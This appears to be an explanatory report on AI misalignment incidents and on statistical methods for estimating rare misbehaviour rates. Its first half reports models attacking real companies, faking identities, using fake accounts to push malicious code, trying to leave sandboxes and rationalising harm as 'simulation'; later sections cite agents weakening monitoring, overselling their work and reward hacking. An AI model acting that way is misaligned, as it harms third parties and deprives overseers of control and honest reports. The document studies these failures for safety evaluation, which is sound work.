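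Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI reported that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation. It revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, which also disclosed the fourth. Anthropic now says it relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. It attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, in which it pursues the task even when that could cause harm.

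The simulation explanation does not fit Opus 4.7. Its reasoning shows that it knew the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it almost never questioned this assumption.

### What the audits had not covered

Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The gap it identifies is that none of its earlier tests was a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real or simulated.

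In an ordinary exercise, testers want the model to persist, and nothing outside the exercise is at risk. Persistence becomes dangerous when the model can succeed only by leaving the exercise and can't be sure that what lies outside is fake. A test with only one of these features could miss the problem.

A test with a task that was impossible from the start would have resembled some of the four incidents more than others. For the internal research model and the early Opus 4.6, the task became impossible only partway through. Opus 4.7 still had its proper target but couldn't find the answer there. Anthropic isn't sure whether Mythos 5's plan was the solution that the exercise's designers intended.

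Anthropic had seen both faults before, in milder forms. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running processes for users' credentials. Testing had therefore revealed the kinds of misbehaviour but not how far a model would take them.

Testing also gave a faint warning about Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version of the model with tasks that had a legitimate obstacle and rewarded only accepting failure, and another version without them. The version without these tasks did slightly worse in the alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and it still scored about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose that version because staff found it much more usable. The company now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake.

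Mythos 5 did score worse than Mythos Preview on a later test of biased reasoning, averaging about 4 compared with about 2.4 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. But Anthropic built the test from scenarios that had already brought out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other released models, which may exaggerate the gap.

A short test of whether Mythos 5 could tell a real website from a fake one could even have been reassuring, because the model would have done fairly well. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result it had received during its incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident itself, Mythos 5 clearly made that judgment only three times, for about 1% of its actions.

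The length of the runs also mattered. When Anthropic replayed the incident with an added reminder of which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum and is now adapting its audits to include runs of thousands of turns.

Before release, METR (2026), an outside evaluator, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The aim was to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities, not to test for the behavior seen in the incidents. METR did notice that the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions on difficult tasks.

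### The reconstruction

After the incidents, Anthropic built the test it had been missing. An automated auditor puts the model in a misconfigured hacking exercise whose only solution lies outside the stated scope, on a realistic simulated internet. The original exercises were slightly different, because their instructions did not define a scope. A run counts as severe if the model fakes an identity, plants something malicious, deceives a person or breaks into a third party's system.

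Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. If each model had 150 runs, as Anthropic's wording suggests, each figure has a margin of error of six to eight percentage points. The drop from Mythos 5 to its successors in this test is therefore too large to be chance, but the two-point difference between the successors could easily be.

Anthropic also tested whether models would try to break out of a sandbox when ordinary technical work, such as software or data engineering, couldn't be finished inside it. The two tests rank the models differently:

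| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its released models across these tests, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often than Mythos 5 did. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs, yet it scores better in the reconstruction (first column) than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic presents as improvements. The reconstruction may mainly capture the way Mythos 5 failed. Opus 4.7's mistake was about permission, and detecting it may require a different test.

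Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in more than half of the sandbox runs, although nobody had told it to conduct a cyberattack. Anthropic considers these behaviours unlikely in ordinary use, where Claude gets no such instruction. The sandbox results don't show that the behaviour is common, because the model could not complete the tasks honestly, but they do show that it can occur without an instruction to hack.

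### Why 82% is not a field rate

The auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour and adapts to what the model does, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed scenario would give. Anthropic also doesn't know how often conditions such as an impossible task or unclear permission arise in deployment. And the reconstruction is a simulation, so a model that concludes it is in one is correct.

The hardest caveat to weigh is that in every run where a model did severe harm, it had expressed the belief that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. Believing the situation was fake may have made the rates too high, as it may have for GPT-6 Astra's outside attacks in simulated exercises. Anthropic suspects that its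 simulated people sometimes revealed that they weren't real, because a language model wrote their messages.

But Mythos 5's belief that the internet was simulated may be partly an excuse. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model's output described it as real, or at least hedged, rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in roughly 45% of replays with or without the added evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

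The UK AI Security Institute, which had a separate incident with Mythos 5, is less willing to discount such results. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' better behaviour. Anthropic's figures can't settle this, because awareness of being tested could either raise or lower a misbehaviour rate.

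### Two chances multiplied together

The 82% is the chance of misbehaviour once the conditions have occurred. The overall rate is that chance multiplied by the share of tasks in which the conditions occur, plus the share of all tasks in which misbehaviour occurs without them.

In this hypothetical example, a company runs a million agent tasks a month, and severe harm happens only under the risky conditions. The table uses the reconstruction's rates for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

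| How often the conditions arise | Tasks affected | Severe cases at 82% | Severe cases at 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 1,000 | 1,000 | 820 | 330 |
| 1 task in 100,000 | 10 | about 8 | about 3 |
| 1 task in 10 million | 0.1 | about 1 a year | about 1 every 2½ years |

The better model reduces the harm by a factor of 2.5 in every row. The frequency of the conditions changes the harm by a factor of 10,000 between the top and bottom rows, and nobody has measured that frequency. If an operator switched to the better model and then gave it three times as many risky tasks, the number of severe cases would rise slightly.

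The chance that the conditions arise and the chance that a model misbehaves under them call for different remedies. Closing the internet connection would have removed the conditions, and Anthropic believes this would have prevented all four incidents. Training is meant to make misbehaviour less likely if such a barrier fails.

A model's behavior affects which situations it meets, because it can help to create them. The early Opus 4.6, for example, made its own task impossible. A more persistent or more capable model will probably get into more ambiguous situations, so the rate at which an older model met them would be a poor guide to how often the newer one will.

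Even once the conditions are fixed, the misbehaviour rate also varies with the details of the scenario. When Anthropic replayed the point at which Opus 4.7 found the real company, the model acted against it in about 69% of replays. Adding a banner that forbade access cut this to about 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 5's behaviour varied even more between incidents. In three of them, Anthropic had it take the next turn just before the harmful step. It declined to proceed every time in Mythos 5's incident but almost never in the internal research model's. The 31% in the reconstruction is an average over one set of invented details, and another set could give a very different figure.

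### A rate from the real internet

The 82% can be compared with the rate in the UK AISI incident. In July 2026 the institute gave several models a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. According to UK AISI, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, a rate of 21%. The other was a GPT-5.6 Sol run.

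Mythos 5's rate in the reconstruction was about four times the institute's. With only 43 runs, the institute's figure is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 35%, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The auditor's pressure probably explains some of it. The definitions also differ, since the reconstruction counts any deception or false identity in an invented world, while the institute counted actions that reached real people.

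The 21% figure applies only to one challenge, with the internet open and the safeguards off. The institute said that its test conditions don't reflect commercial use of Mythos 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic offers that model only by invitation, for defensive security work. The institute found no resulting real-world harm. In the most serious case, the model used fake accounts to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

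### The search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained access to real systems. That search missed the incident involving the early Opus 4.6 because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from its security team, other evaluations, training and elsewhere. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

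This makes it unlikely that Anthropic's records contain many more cases like these. But finding four known incidents is only a modest test of the search. A search that finds half of all such cases would have about a 6% chance of finding all four, and one that finds 80% would have about a 41% chance. Anthropic also knew what the four incidents looked like before it designed the search.

Dividing the number of bad runs by the size of each search gives rates that look nothing like those from the reconstruction:

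| Source | Bad runs | Rate | What the runs had in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, Mythos 5 | about 123 of 150 | 82% | Designed to have the risky conditions |
| UK AISI's challenge, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | Internet deliberately open |
| Anthropic's first search | 6 of 141,006 | 4 per 100,000 | Hacking tests that might have had internet access |
| Anthropic's wider search | 7 of 481 million | 1.5 per 100 million | Almost anything Anthropic had recorded in testing and training |

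None of these figures is a rate for deployed systems. The last two mix several models, and in most of the 481 million transcripts a model had no opportunity to harm an outsider. Quoting "seven in 481 million" as evidence of safety would be as misleading as quoting 82% as the chance that Claude will attack somebody. Anthropic's description of the wider search doesn't mention customers' conversations, so it leaves open how often the same conditions occur in those conversations.

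### METR's investigation

Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. METR gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

While gathering material for METR under the agreement, before the investigation had properly begun, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed, including the record of the fourth incident.

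METR doesn't appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Its two later publications about Anthropic cover other questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) uses only the company's August report, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. For now, the explanation of the four incidents and the claim that newer models would do better both rest on Anthropic's own analysis. Anthropic has not yet studied the early Opus 4.6 in the same depth as the other models.

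## Can people outside a company check its forecasts?

Outsiders can verify that OpenAI made its GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, because Williams and colleagues filed them on a public website with dates. But the measured rates came from about 700,000 private conversations, so outsiders can't verify the outcomes. To their credit, the researchers found and reported their own copying mistake in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, but nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed it.

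OpenAI can't simply publish its users' conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) asked whether outsiders could use public ones instead. Their post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, appeared on OpenAI's research blog.

### Replaying conversations from 2023 and 2024

As a substitute, OpenAI used WildChat, a collection of about a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its makers gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the users agreed to have their anonymised chats published. OpenAI drew about 100,000 of these conversations at random and had recent models rewrite the last reply in each. For example, GPT-5.4 wrote a new answer to a question that someone had asked GPT-3.5 in 2023. A grader then labelled the new replies.

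Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. This is a surprisingly small loss for data two or three years out of date, and most categories were within a factor of three on average. Individual estimates could be much further off. Sheahan and Carroll, who also included GPT-5 and the older model o3, report that 95% of WildChat estimates fell within a factor of about 11 of the rate in deployment. If the estimate is 10 per 100,000, the true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

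WildChat is a weak check on a company's forecast. If a company predicted 10 cases per 100,000 turns and an outsider replaying WildChat conversations found 30, either figure could be right. Only a gap of roughly tenfold or more would be strong evidence against the forecast.

WildChat was also only modestly useful for comparing models. Comparisons based on this public dataset identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right half the time.

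Outsiders might forecast better if companies published the measured rates of models already in service. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2 was wrong by a factor of about 1.8 on average, compared with 2.44 for forecasts from WildChat across three models. But outsiders would have to trust that the published rates were accurate.

### Where the public chats fall short

Estimates from WildChat were least accurate for behaviour that involves tools or extended work. Sheahan and Carroll single out six such categories: misrepresenting completed work, promising background work, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. They report that errors in these six were about 37 times larger than in the other categories.

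That figure probably overstates the typical error. The same post gives a mean error factor of 3.6 for all eight categories of misaligned behaviour, including these six. An error factor can't be below 1, so if the six were typically 37 times worse than the rest, the mean would be far above 3.6. A few very large errors probably dominate the 37, while the 3.6 comes from a kind of average that gives them less weight. An outsider still can't tell in advance which estimates have the very large errors.

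The results are uneven. For example, calculator hacking is one of the six categories, but GPT-5.1 did it about as often on WildChat as in real use.

The weakness comes partly from the chats. In about 67% of the sampled conversations, the user sent only one or two messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. People who know their chats will be published may also avoid sensitive subjects. Because the field rates came from ChatGPT, the test does not cover coding agents such as Codex.

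Newer public chats are available in a WildChat release that runs to July 2025 and includes conversations with GPT-4o and o1. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) uses this release to study how response times affect users. But the release leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, so replaying it would probably underestimate rates of harassment, hate and similar categories.

### Grading without the model's reasoning

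OpenAI's graders normally read the chain of thought when they look for misaligned behaviour, but outsiders usually can't see it. To imitate an outsider's position, the researchers hid the chain of thought from the grader. For the three GPT-5 models, the mean error factor for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.115). With GPT-5 and o3 included, it rose from 3.6 to 4.0.

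The error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it was about three times larger. This makes sense because a confident answer reads the same whether or not the model was uncertain.

Even without the reasoning, OpenAI's researchers had advantages that outsiders lack. They ran the models with the same safety software that ChatGPT uses, and they had OpenAI's own graders. An outside tester would usually have to use the API, and Kirgis and colleagues found that models can behave differently there than in ChatGPT. OpenAI's published forecast errors are therefore probably close to the best an outsider could achieve with these data.

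Nobody has shown that the method works for other companies' models. OpenAI validated the method itself, on its own models, and WildChat consists of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat is especially good at predicting the behavior of OpenAI's models, and they encourage other developers to run the same test.

### The match with Anthropic's audits

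Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from different companies. They had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They didn't give it a list of categories, because companies differ on what counts as misaligned.

They then compared the ranking with published results from Petri, the automated auditing tool that Anthropic has used on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Eleven models appeared in both sets of results. The rank correlation was 0.973, where 1 would mean identical order, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings.

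The agreement is odd because the two methods look for different things. Petri's scenarios test for deception, resistance to oversight and other high-stakes failures, while most WildChat users wanted everyday help. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them:

- WildChat may pick up a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high.
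- Petri's overall score may depend mostly on ordinary failures, such as invented facts or complying too readily, so that both methods measure general quality.

If Petri mostly measures general quality, the match is not evidence that everyday chats reveal dangerous behaviour. Claude Mythos 5 is weak evidence for this view, since Anthropic's alignment tests before release did not show how severe the model's attacks on real systems would be.

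The models' ages could also explain part of the agreement, since both sets of scores follow a similar trend over time. If newer models do better on almost any safety test, two unrelated tests would rank 11 models of different ages similarly. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other would be a stricter test.

Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would have been a better test. Neither ranking uses rates measured in deployment, so their agreement can't show that either one predicts what happens there.

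### What other developers and researchers have published

No developer other than OpenAI appears to have published misalignment rates from before a release alongside rates from real use. None of the articles in the Anthropic alignment blog's index, which runs to July 2026, is described as such a comparison. In its September assessment of the hacking incidents, Anthropic called building evaluations that represent a model's behaviour in deployment "an open research problem". Google DeepMind, government institutes and academics don't appear to have published a comparison either. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) also complains that, across the field, data from use do not validate alignment claims based on benchmarks.

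Some researchers have compared tests with real use, but only to see whether the tests look real. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and code. A judge then mistook the audit for a real session 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. The tested model's rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This suggests unrealistic details had not distorted that rate much, at least for one model on impossible coding tasks. But each comparison set had only 25 to 30 real transcripts, far too few to measure how often users encounter reward hacking.

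The UK AI Security Institute came closer to being able to compare laboratory and field rates. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) collected their coworkers' sessions with Claude Code and ran summaries of the same tasks through a simulated environment. Three Claude models had trouble telling the real sessions from the simulated ones, and the best was right 62% of the time. The institute used the two sets to test how realistic the simulation was, but grading both for misbehaviour would have given a laboratory rate and a field rate for matching tasks.

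Other groups have field data but no forecast. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions and counted a case of misalignment when the developer visibly objected. About 90% of these cases caused the developer extra work or loss of trust rather than irreversible damage. This method misses failures that developers don't notice, such as a false claim that a test passed.

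*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, avoids that problem by having a model read each session and apply written rules, which Transluce has published in full. It covers 8,600 sessions from a public collection called SWE-chat and from Transluce's own staff. In the public sessions, agents severely weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of cases and severely oversold their work in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%.

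This gap matters for OpenAI's coding forecasts, which rest on its own staff's tasks. If outside users' sessions go wrong many times more often than a research organisation's, a forecast based on staff use could be far too low for customers even if it is accurate for staff. But the two groups may also have used different models and given them different work, which could explain some or all of the gap. The 1.9% also isn't directly comparable with the 0.135% of staff tasks that OpenAI's monitor flagged for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Transluce counts whole sessions while OpenAI counts only the agent's final turn, their definitions of "severe" differ, and most of SWE-chat comes from Claude Code.

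### What access would make a check possible

The options differ mainly in what outsiders would still have to take on trust.

| Arrangement | What outsiders could check | What they would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The company publishes its counts, sample sizes and full grading instructions | The arithmetic, and whether definitions changed between models | The sample and the labels |
| The company tests a public dataset against its private rates and publishes the error in each category | The rough size of later models' rates, by replaying the dataset | The private rates, and that the errors stay similar |
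| Users or organisations donate their own logs | Field rates among the donors | That donors resemble other users |
| An auditor runs its own graders inside the company's systems and takes out only the counts | The field rate itself | That the company opened all the relevant logs |

Only the last arrangement would let an outsider confirm the measured rates that OpenAI reports for ChatGPT. The auditor would need to receive the forecast before measuring anything, and to draw the sample itself. It would also need to read some of the flagged and unflagged conversations, with the model's reasoning, to see how often the grader is wrong. With access to the uses that OpenAI's study excluded, such as the API and ChatGPT Enterprise, it could also check whether the forecasts hold there. Privacy is an obstacle but perhaps not a decisive one, since OpenAI already removes identifying details from the conversations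 it grades and publishes only totals. METR's agreement with Anthropic shows that a developer can open its records to an outsider, though for a different purpose.

Outsiders could attempt a check for coding agents without any company's help. The SWE-chat dataset (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) holds almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to share them, and it keeps growing. It links the sessions to the resulting code changes in public projects, so a researcher could often reconstruct the files an agent was working on. On the day a new model came out, the researcher could replay old sessions with it, publish a forecast, and later grade the new sessions in which developers used that model.

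The result would apply to early adopters who work on public code, and collecting enough sessions with one model might take months. The result would also come too late to influence the release, unless the developer gave the researcher early access to the model, as Anthropic did when the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.5.

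## How much data does it take to check a rare rate?

Suppose a researcher grades all of the almost 18,000 coding sessions in the SWE-chat dataset and finds none in which the agent wiped a database. The true rate could still be as high as 1 session in 6,000. At that rate, a tool that handled a million sessions a day would wipe more than 160 databases daily. So access to real conversations is not enough to check the rate of a rare behaviour if the sample is small.

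### What a count of zero rules out

If a model fails at rate p and its responses are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n responses is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

No failures in 100,000 responses is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 3 per 100,000.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) point out in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that finding no failures in a test does not mean the failure rate is zero. They list zero counts from published safety tests, including one that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. The upper limit on the rate in that test is 107 per 100,000. In ChatGPT, 15 of the 20 misbehaviours that OpenAI tracked for GPT-5.4 were rarer than that.

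*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that must succeed 99.999% of the time. Under the same rule, supporting a claim of that reliability by direct testing takes about 300,000 runs without a failure.

When failures do appear, the relative 95% margin of error on their rate is roughly 2 ÷ √(number of failures), so 100 failures give the rate to within about 20%. OpenAI's forecast for extremist content in GPT-5.4 was based on about two flagged replies in 200,000, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1 to 3.6 per 100,000. The rate after release was 4.6 per 100,000, so the forecast was probably too low, but chance could explain much of the error.

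### Telling two rates apart

A developer choosing between two models needs to know whether a rate has changed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the sample this takes. For two models that answer separate sets of prompts, it becomes

n per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 10 and 15 per 100,000, the first factor is 7.85, the bracket is about 0.00025 and the squared difference is 0.0000000025, so telling the rates apart takes about 785,000 responses from each model. The table gives sample sizes for other cases.

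| Old model's rate, per 100,000 | To detect a rise of 20% | To detect a rise of 50% | To detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 430,000 | 78,000 | 24,000 |
| 10 | 4.3 million | 785,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 | 43 million | 7.8 million | 2.4 million |

By the same formula, OpenAI's samples of about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4 would detect a doubling from 10 to 20 per 100,000 about 95% of the time. They would detect a rise from 10 to 15 slightly less than half the time. So when a change in one of the rarer categories is that small, even its "true" direction is uncertain.

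Miller recommends giving both models the same prompts, which reduces the sample needed if they tend to fail on the same ones. If both models failed on the same 5 of every 100,000 messages, the sample needed would fall from 785,000 to about 470,000. Replays allow this because the old and new models can answer the same user's message. In real use, each message normally goes to one model, so checking a predicted change after release can take more data than predicting it did.

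### OpenAI's threshold for noticing something new

Detecting a new kind of misbehaviour is harder than counting a known one, because an auditor may not recognise a single odd reply as part of a pattern. Williams and colleagues worked out in advance how common a new behaviour would have to be for their audit of real traffic to find it:

1. They assumed that the audit notices any new kind of misbehaviour with at least 10 cases in the sample.
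2. They allowed a 5% chance of missing anything and assumed that there were at most 10 new kinds, which leaves 0.5% for each.
3. They looked for the rate at which the sample would have only a 0.5% chance of containing fewer than 10 cases. That takes an expected count of 20. An expected count of 10 would be far too low, since the sample would then contain fewer than 10 cases about 46% of the time.
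4. With about 700,000 sampled responses, the threshold is 20 ÷ 700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000.

The finding that GPT-5.4 showed no new kind of misbehaviour relied on this threshold. At a service that produces a billion replies a day, a behaviour just below the threshold would occur more than 28,000 times daily.

If the audit needed 50 cases to spot a pattern, the threshold would rise to about 10 per 100,000. The threshold would be the same if the audit instead covered 200,000 replayed conversations, roughly the number behind the GPT-5.4 forecast. An audit before release could therefore miss patterns that the same audit would find afterwards.

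A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would appear 0.1 times on average in a simulation of a million conversations, so the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. It takes 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and 200 million to meet the standard in the four steps above.

### When 700,000 turns count as 250,000

All these formulas assume that each response is a separate piece of evidence. Turns from one conversation aren't. If a user has drawn the model into a delusional story by the fifth turn, the sixth will probably be bad too. For conversations of equal length, Miller's correction for grouped data reduces to

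effective sample = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of turns per conversation. The correlation ρ is 0 if a bad turn makes other bad turns in the same conversation no more likely, and 1 if all turns in a conversation are alike. With 10 turns per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so 700,000 turns are as informative as 250,000 independent ones. OpenAI's threshold for new behaviours would rise from 2.9 to about 8 per 100,000.

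A correlation of 0.2 is plausible. One of Miller's real examples is a mathematics test that has the same 250 questions in ten languages. The proper margin of error was 1.88 times the naive one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 and makes the 2,500 answers worth about 700 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the proper margin was three times the naive one.

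OpenAI seems to have avoided the problem within conversations, because its graders label only the final turn and its sample sizes count conversations. But one person may still contribute several conversations, so a few users could account for many cases of behaviour such as encouraging emotional dependence.

Standard errors may often be too small in other evaluations as well. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is half as large as it should be, the sample looks four times as large as it is. Collecting more data also doesn't remove a grader's false alarms.

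### Oversampling risky conversations

Since precision depends on the number of failures, a tester can look where failures are likely and then correct for having done so. In this invented example, a classifier marks 1% of conversations as risky, and the tester grades 100,000 from each group:

| Group | Share of traffic | Failures found | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as risky | 1% | 90 | 90 |
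| Everything else | 99% | 0 | 0 |

The overall estimate is 0.01 × 90 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.9 failures per 100,000 conversations. Finding 90 failures by random sampling would have taken about 10 million conversations.

Zero failures in 100,000, as in the second row, still allows a rate of 3 per 100,000 in the 99% of traffic that the classifier labeled safe, so the overall rate could be almost 4 per 100,000. A random sample of 200,000 with two failures has about the same upper limit. Oversampling gives a much better estimate only if the tester can trust the classifier not to miss a kind of failure, and it is most likely to miss new kinds.

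Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for future versions of deployment simulation but have not tried it.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested automated methods for estimating rare rates on models small enough that they could measure the true rates directly. They ran 4.3 billion random inputs to learn how often each model produced particular words, then chose words with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method estimated those rates from about 65,000 runs. The best methods searched for inputs likely to produce the word, sampled them heavily and reweighted the results to correct for the oversampling. These methods were more accurate than ones that extrapolate from the model's internal activity, and both kinds were more accurate than random sampling.

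The test was artificial, since its inputs were randomly chosen words and the "behaviour" was a single word. Wu and Hilton also point out that reweighting doesn't work when nobody can find an input that triggers the failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* therefore argues for methods that estimate the risk without finding such an input. Extrapolating from internal activity is an early attempt at such a method.

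Outsiders can use a cruder method that needs only a model's replies, described by Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. It keeps the prompts that produced the most extreme replies, explores similar prompts, and repeats. The estimated rate is the product of the shares kept at each step and the share of the final set that crosses the danger threshold. If the method keeps the top 10% three times and 30% of the last set crosses the threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues applied it to 10 open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations, looking for excessively long replies and, in the open models, endless repetition. But the estimate depends on the software that generates the prompts from random numbers. They say that their probabilities are reference measures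 and do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

### Making the model fail more often

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth try. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 attempts at each request, the model had responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.

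Angell and colleagues avoid making 10,000 attempts per request by altering the model's internal activity to make an unsafe copy. They sample answers from the copy and weight each one by how much more or less likely the real model was to give it than the copy. If 100 of 500 answers from the copy were harmful and each was 2,000 times less likely from the real model, the estimate would be 100/500 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Their estimates agreed with brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts in two of the models, on 20 leading questions for each trait.

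The comparison leaves out requests for which brute force found no harmful answer, so it is weak evidence about rates far below 1 in 10,000. The method requires the model's weights, which developers have but most outsiders don't. It also estimates the rate for one prompt at a time, and rewording a prompt can change its rate greatly. For one question about belittling people, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from a model called Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 after a harmless-looking rewrite. Estimating a rate in deployment would require doing this across the prompts people actually send, which Angell and colleagues leave to future work.

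Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model's word probabilities before and after safety training, push them back past their starting point until failures are frequent, and then extrapolate to the trained model's failure rate. In one test, a model had to write code that compares passwords without leaking hints through its running time. Two thousand ordinary runs typically produced no failures, but a single batch of 1,024 runs on the altered model produced 124, enough to estimate the trained model's rate. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, and the method worked for rates as low as about 1 in 100,000.

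This approach assumes that the exaggerated model fails in the same way as the real one. A comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post about a similar method, gives a hypothetical counterexample in which the exaggerated model insults people with "numbskull", while the real model's rare insults are mostly "buffoon". Extrapolating back would give the rate of "numbskull" and miss most of the insults. Reichherzer and colleagues found a related problem with longer pieces of code, which can fail in several ways. Reweighting sometimes gave estimates that were far off for this code, and extrapolation did better.

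### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

The methods above work by producing many failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) warn in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that producing severe failures may itself be dangerous, and Anthropic's hacking exercises have already harmed outsiders during testing. An alternative is to measure how close each prompt comes to causing a failure and extrapolate from the closest ones.

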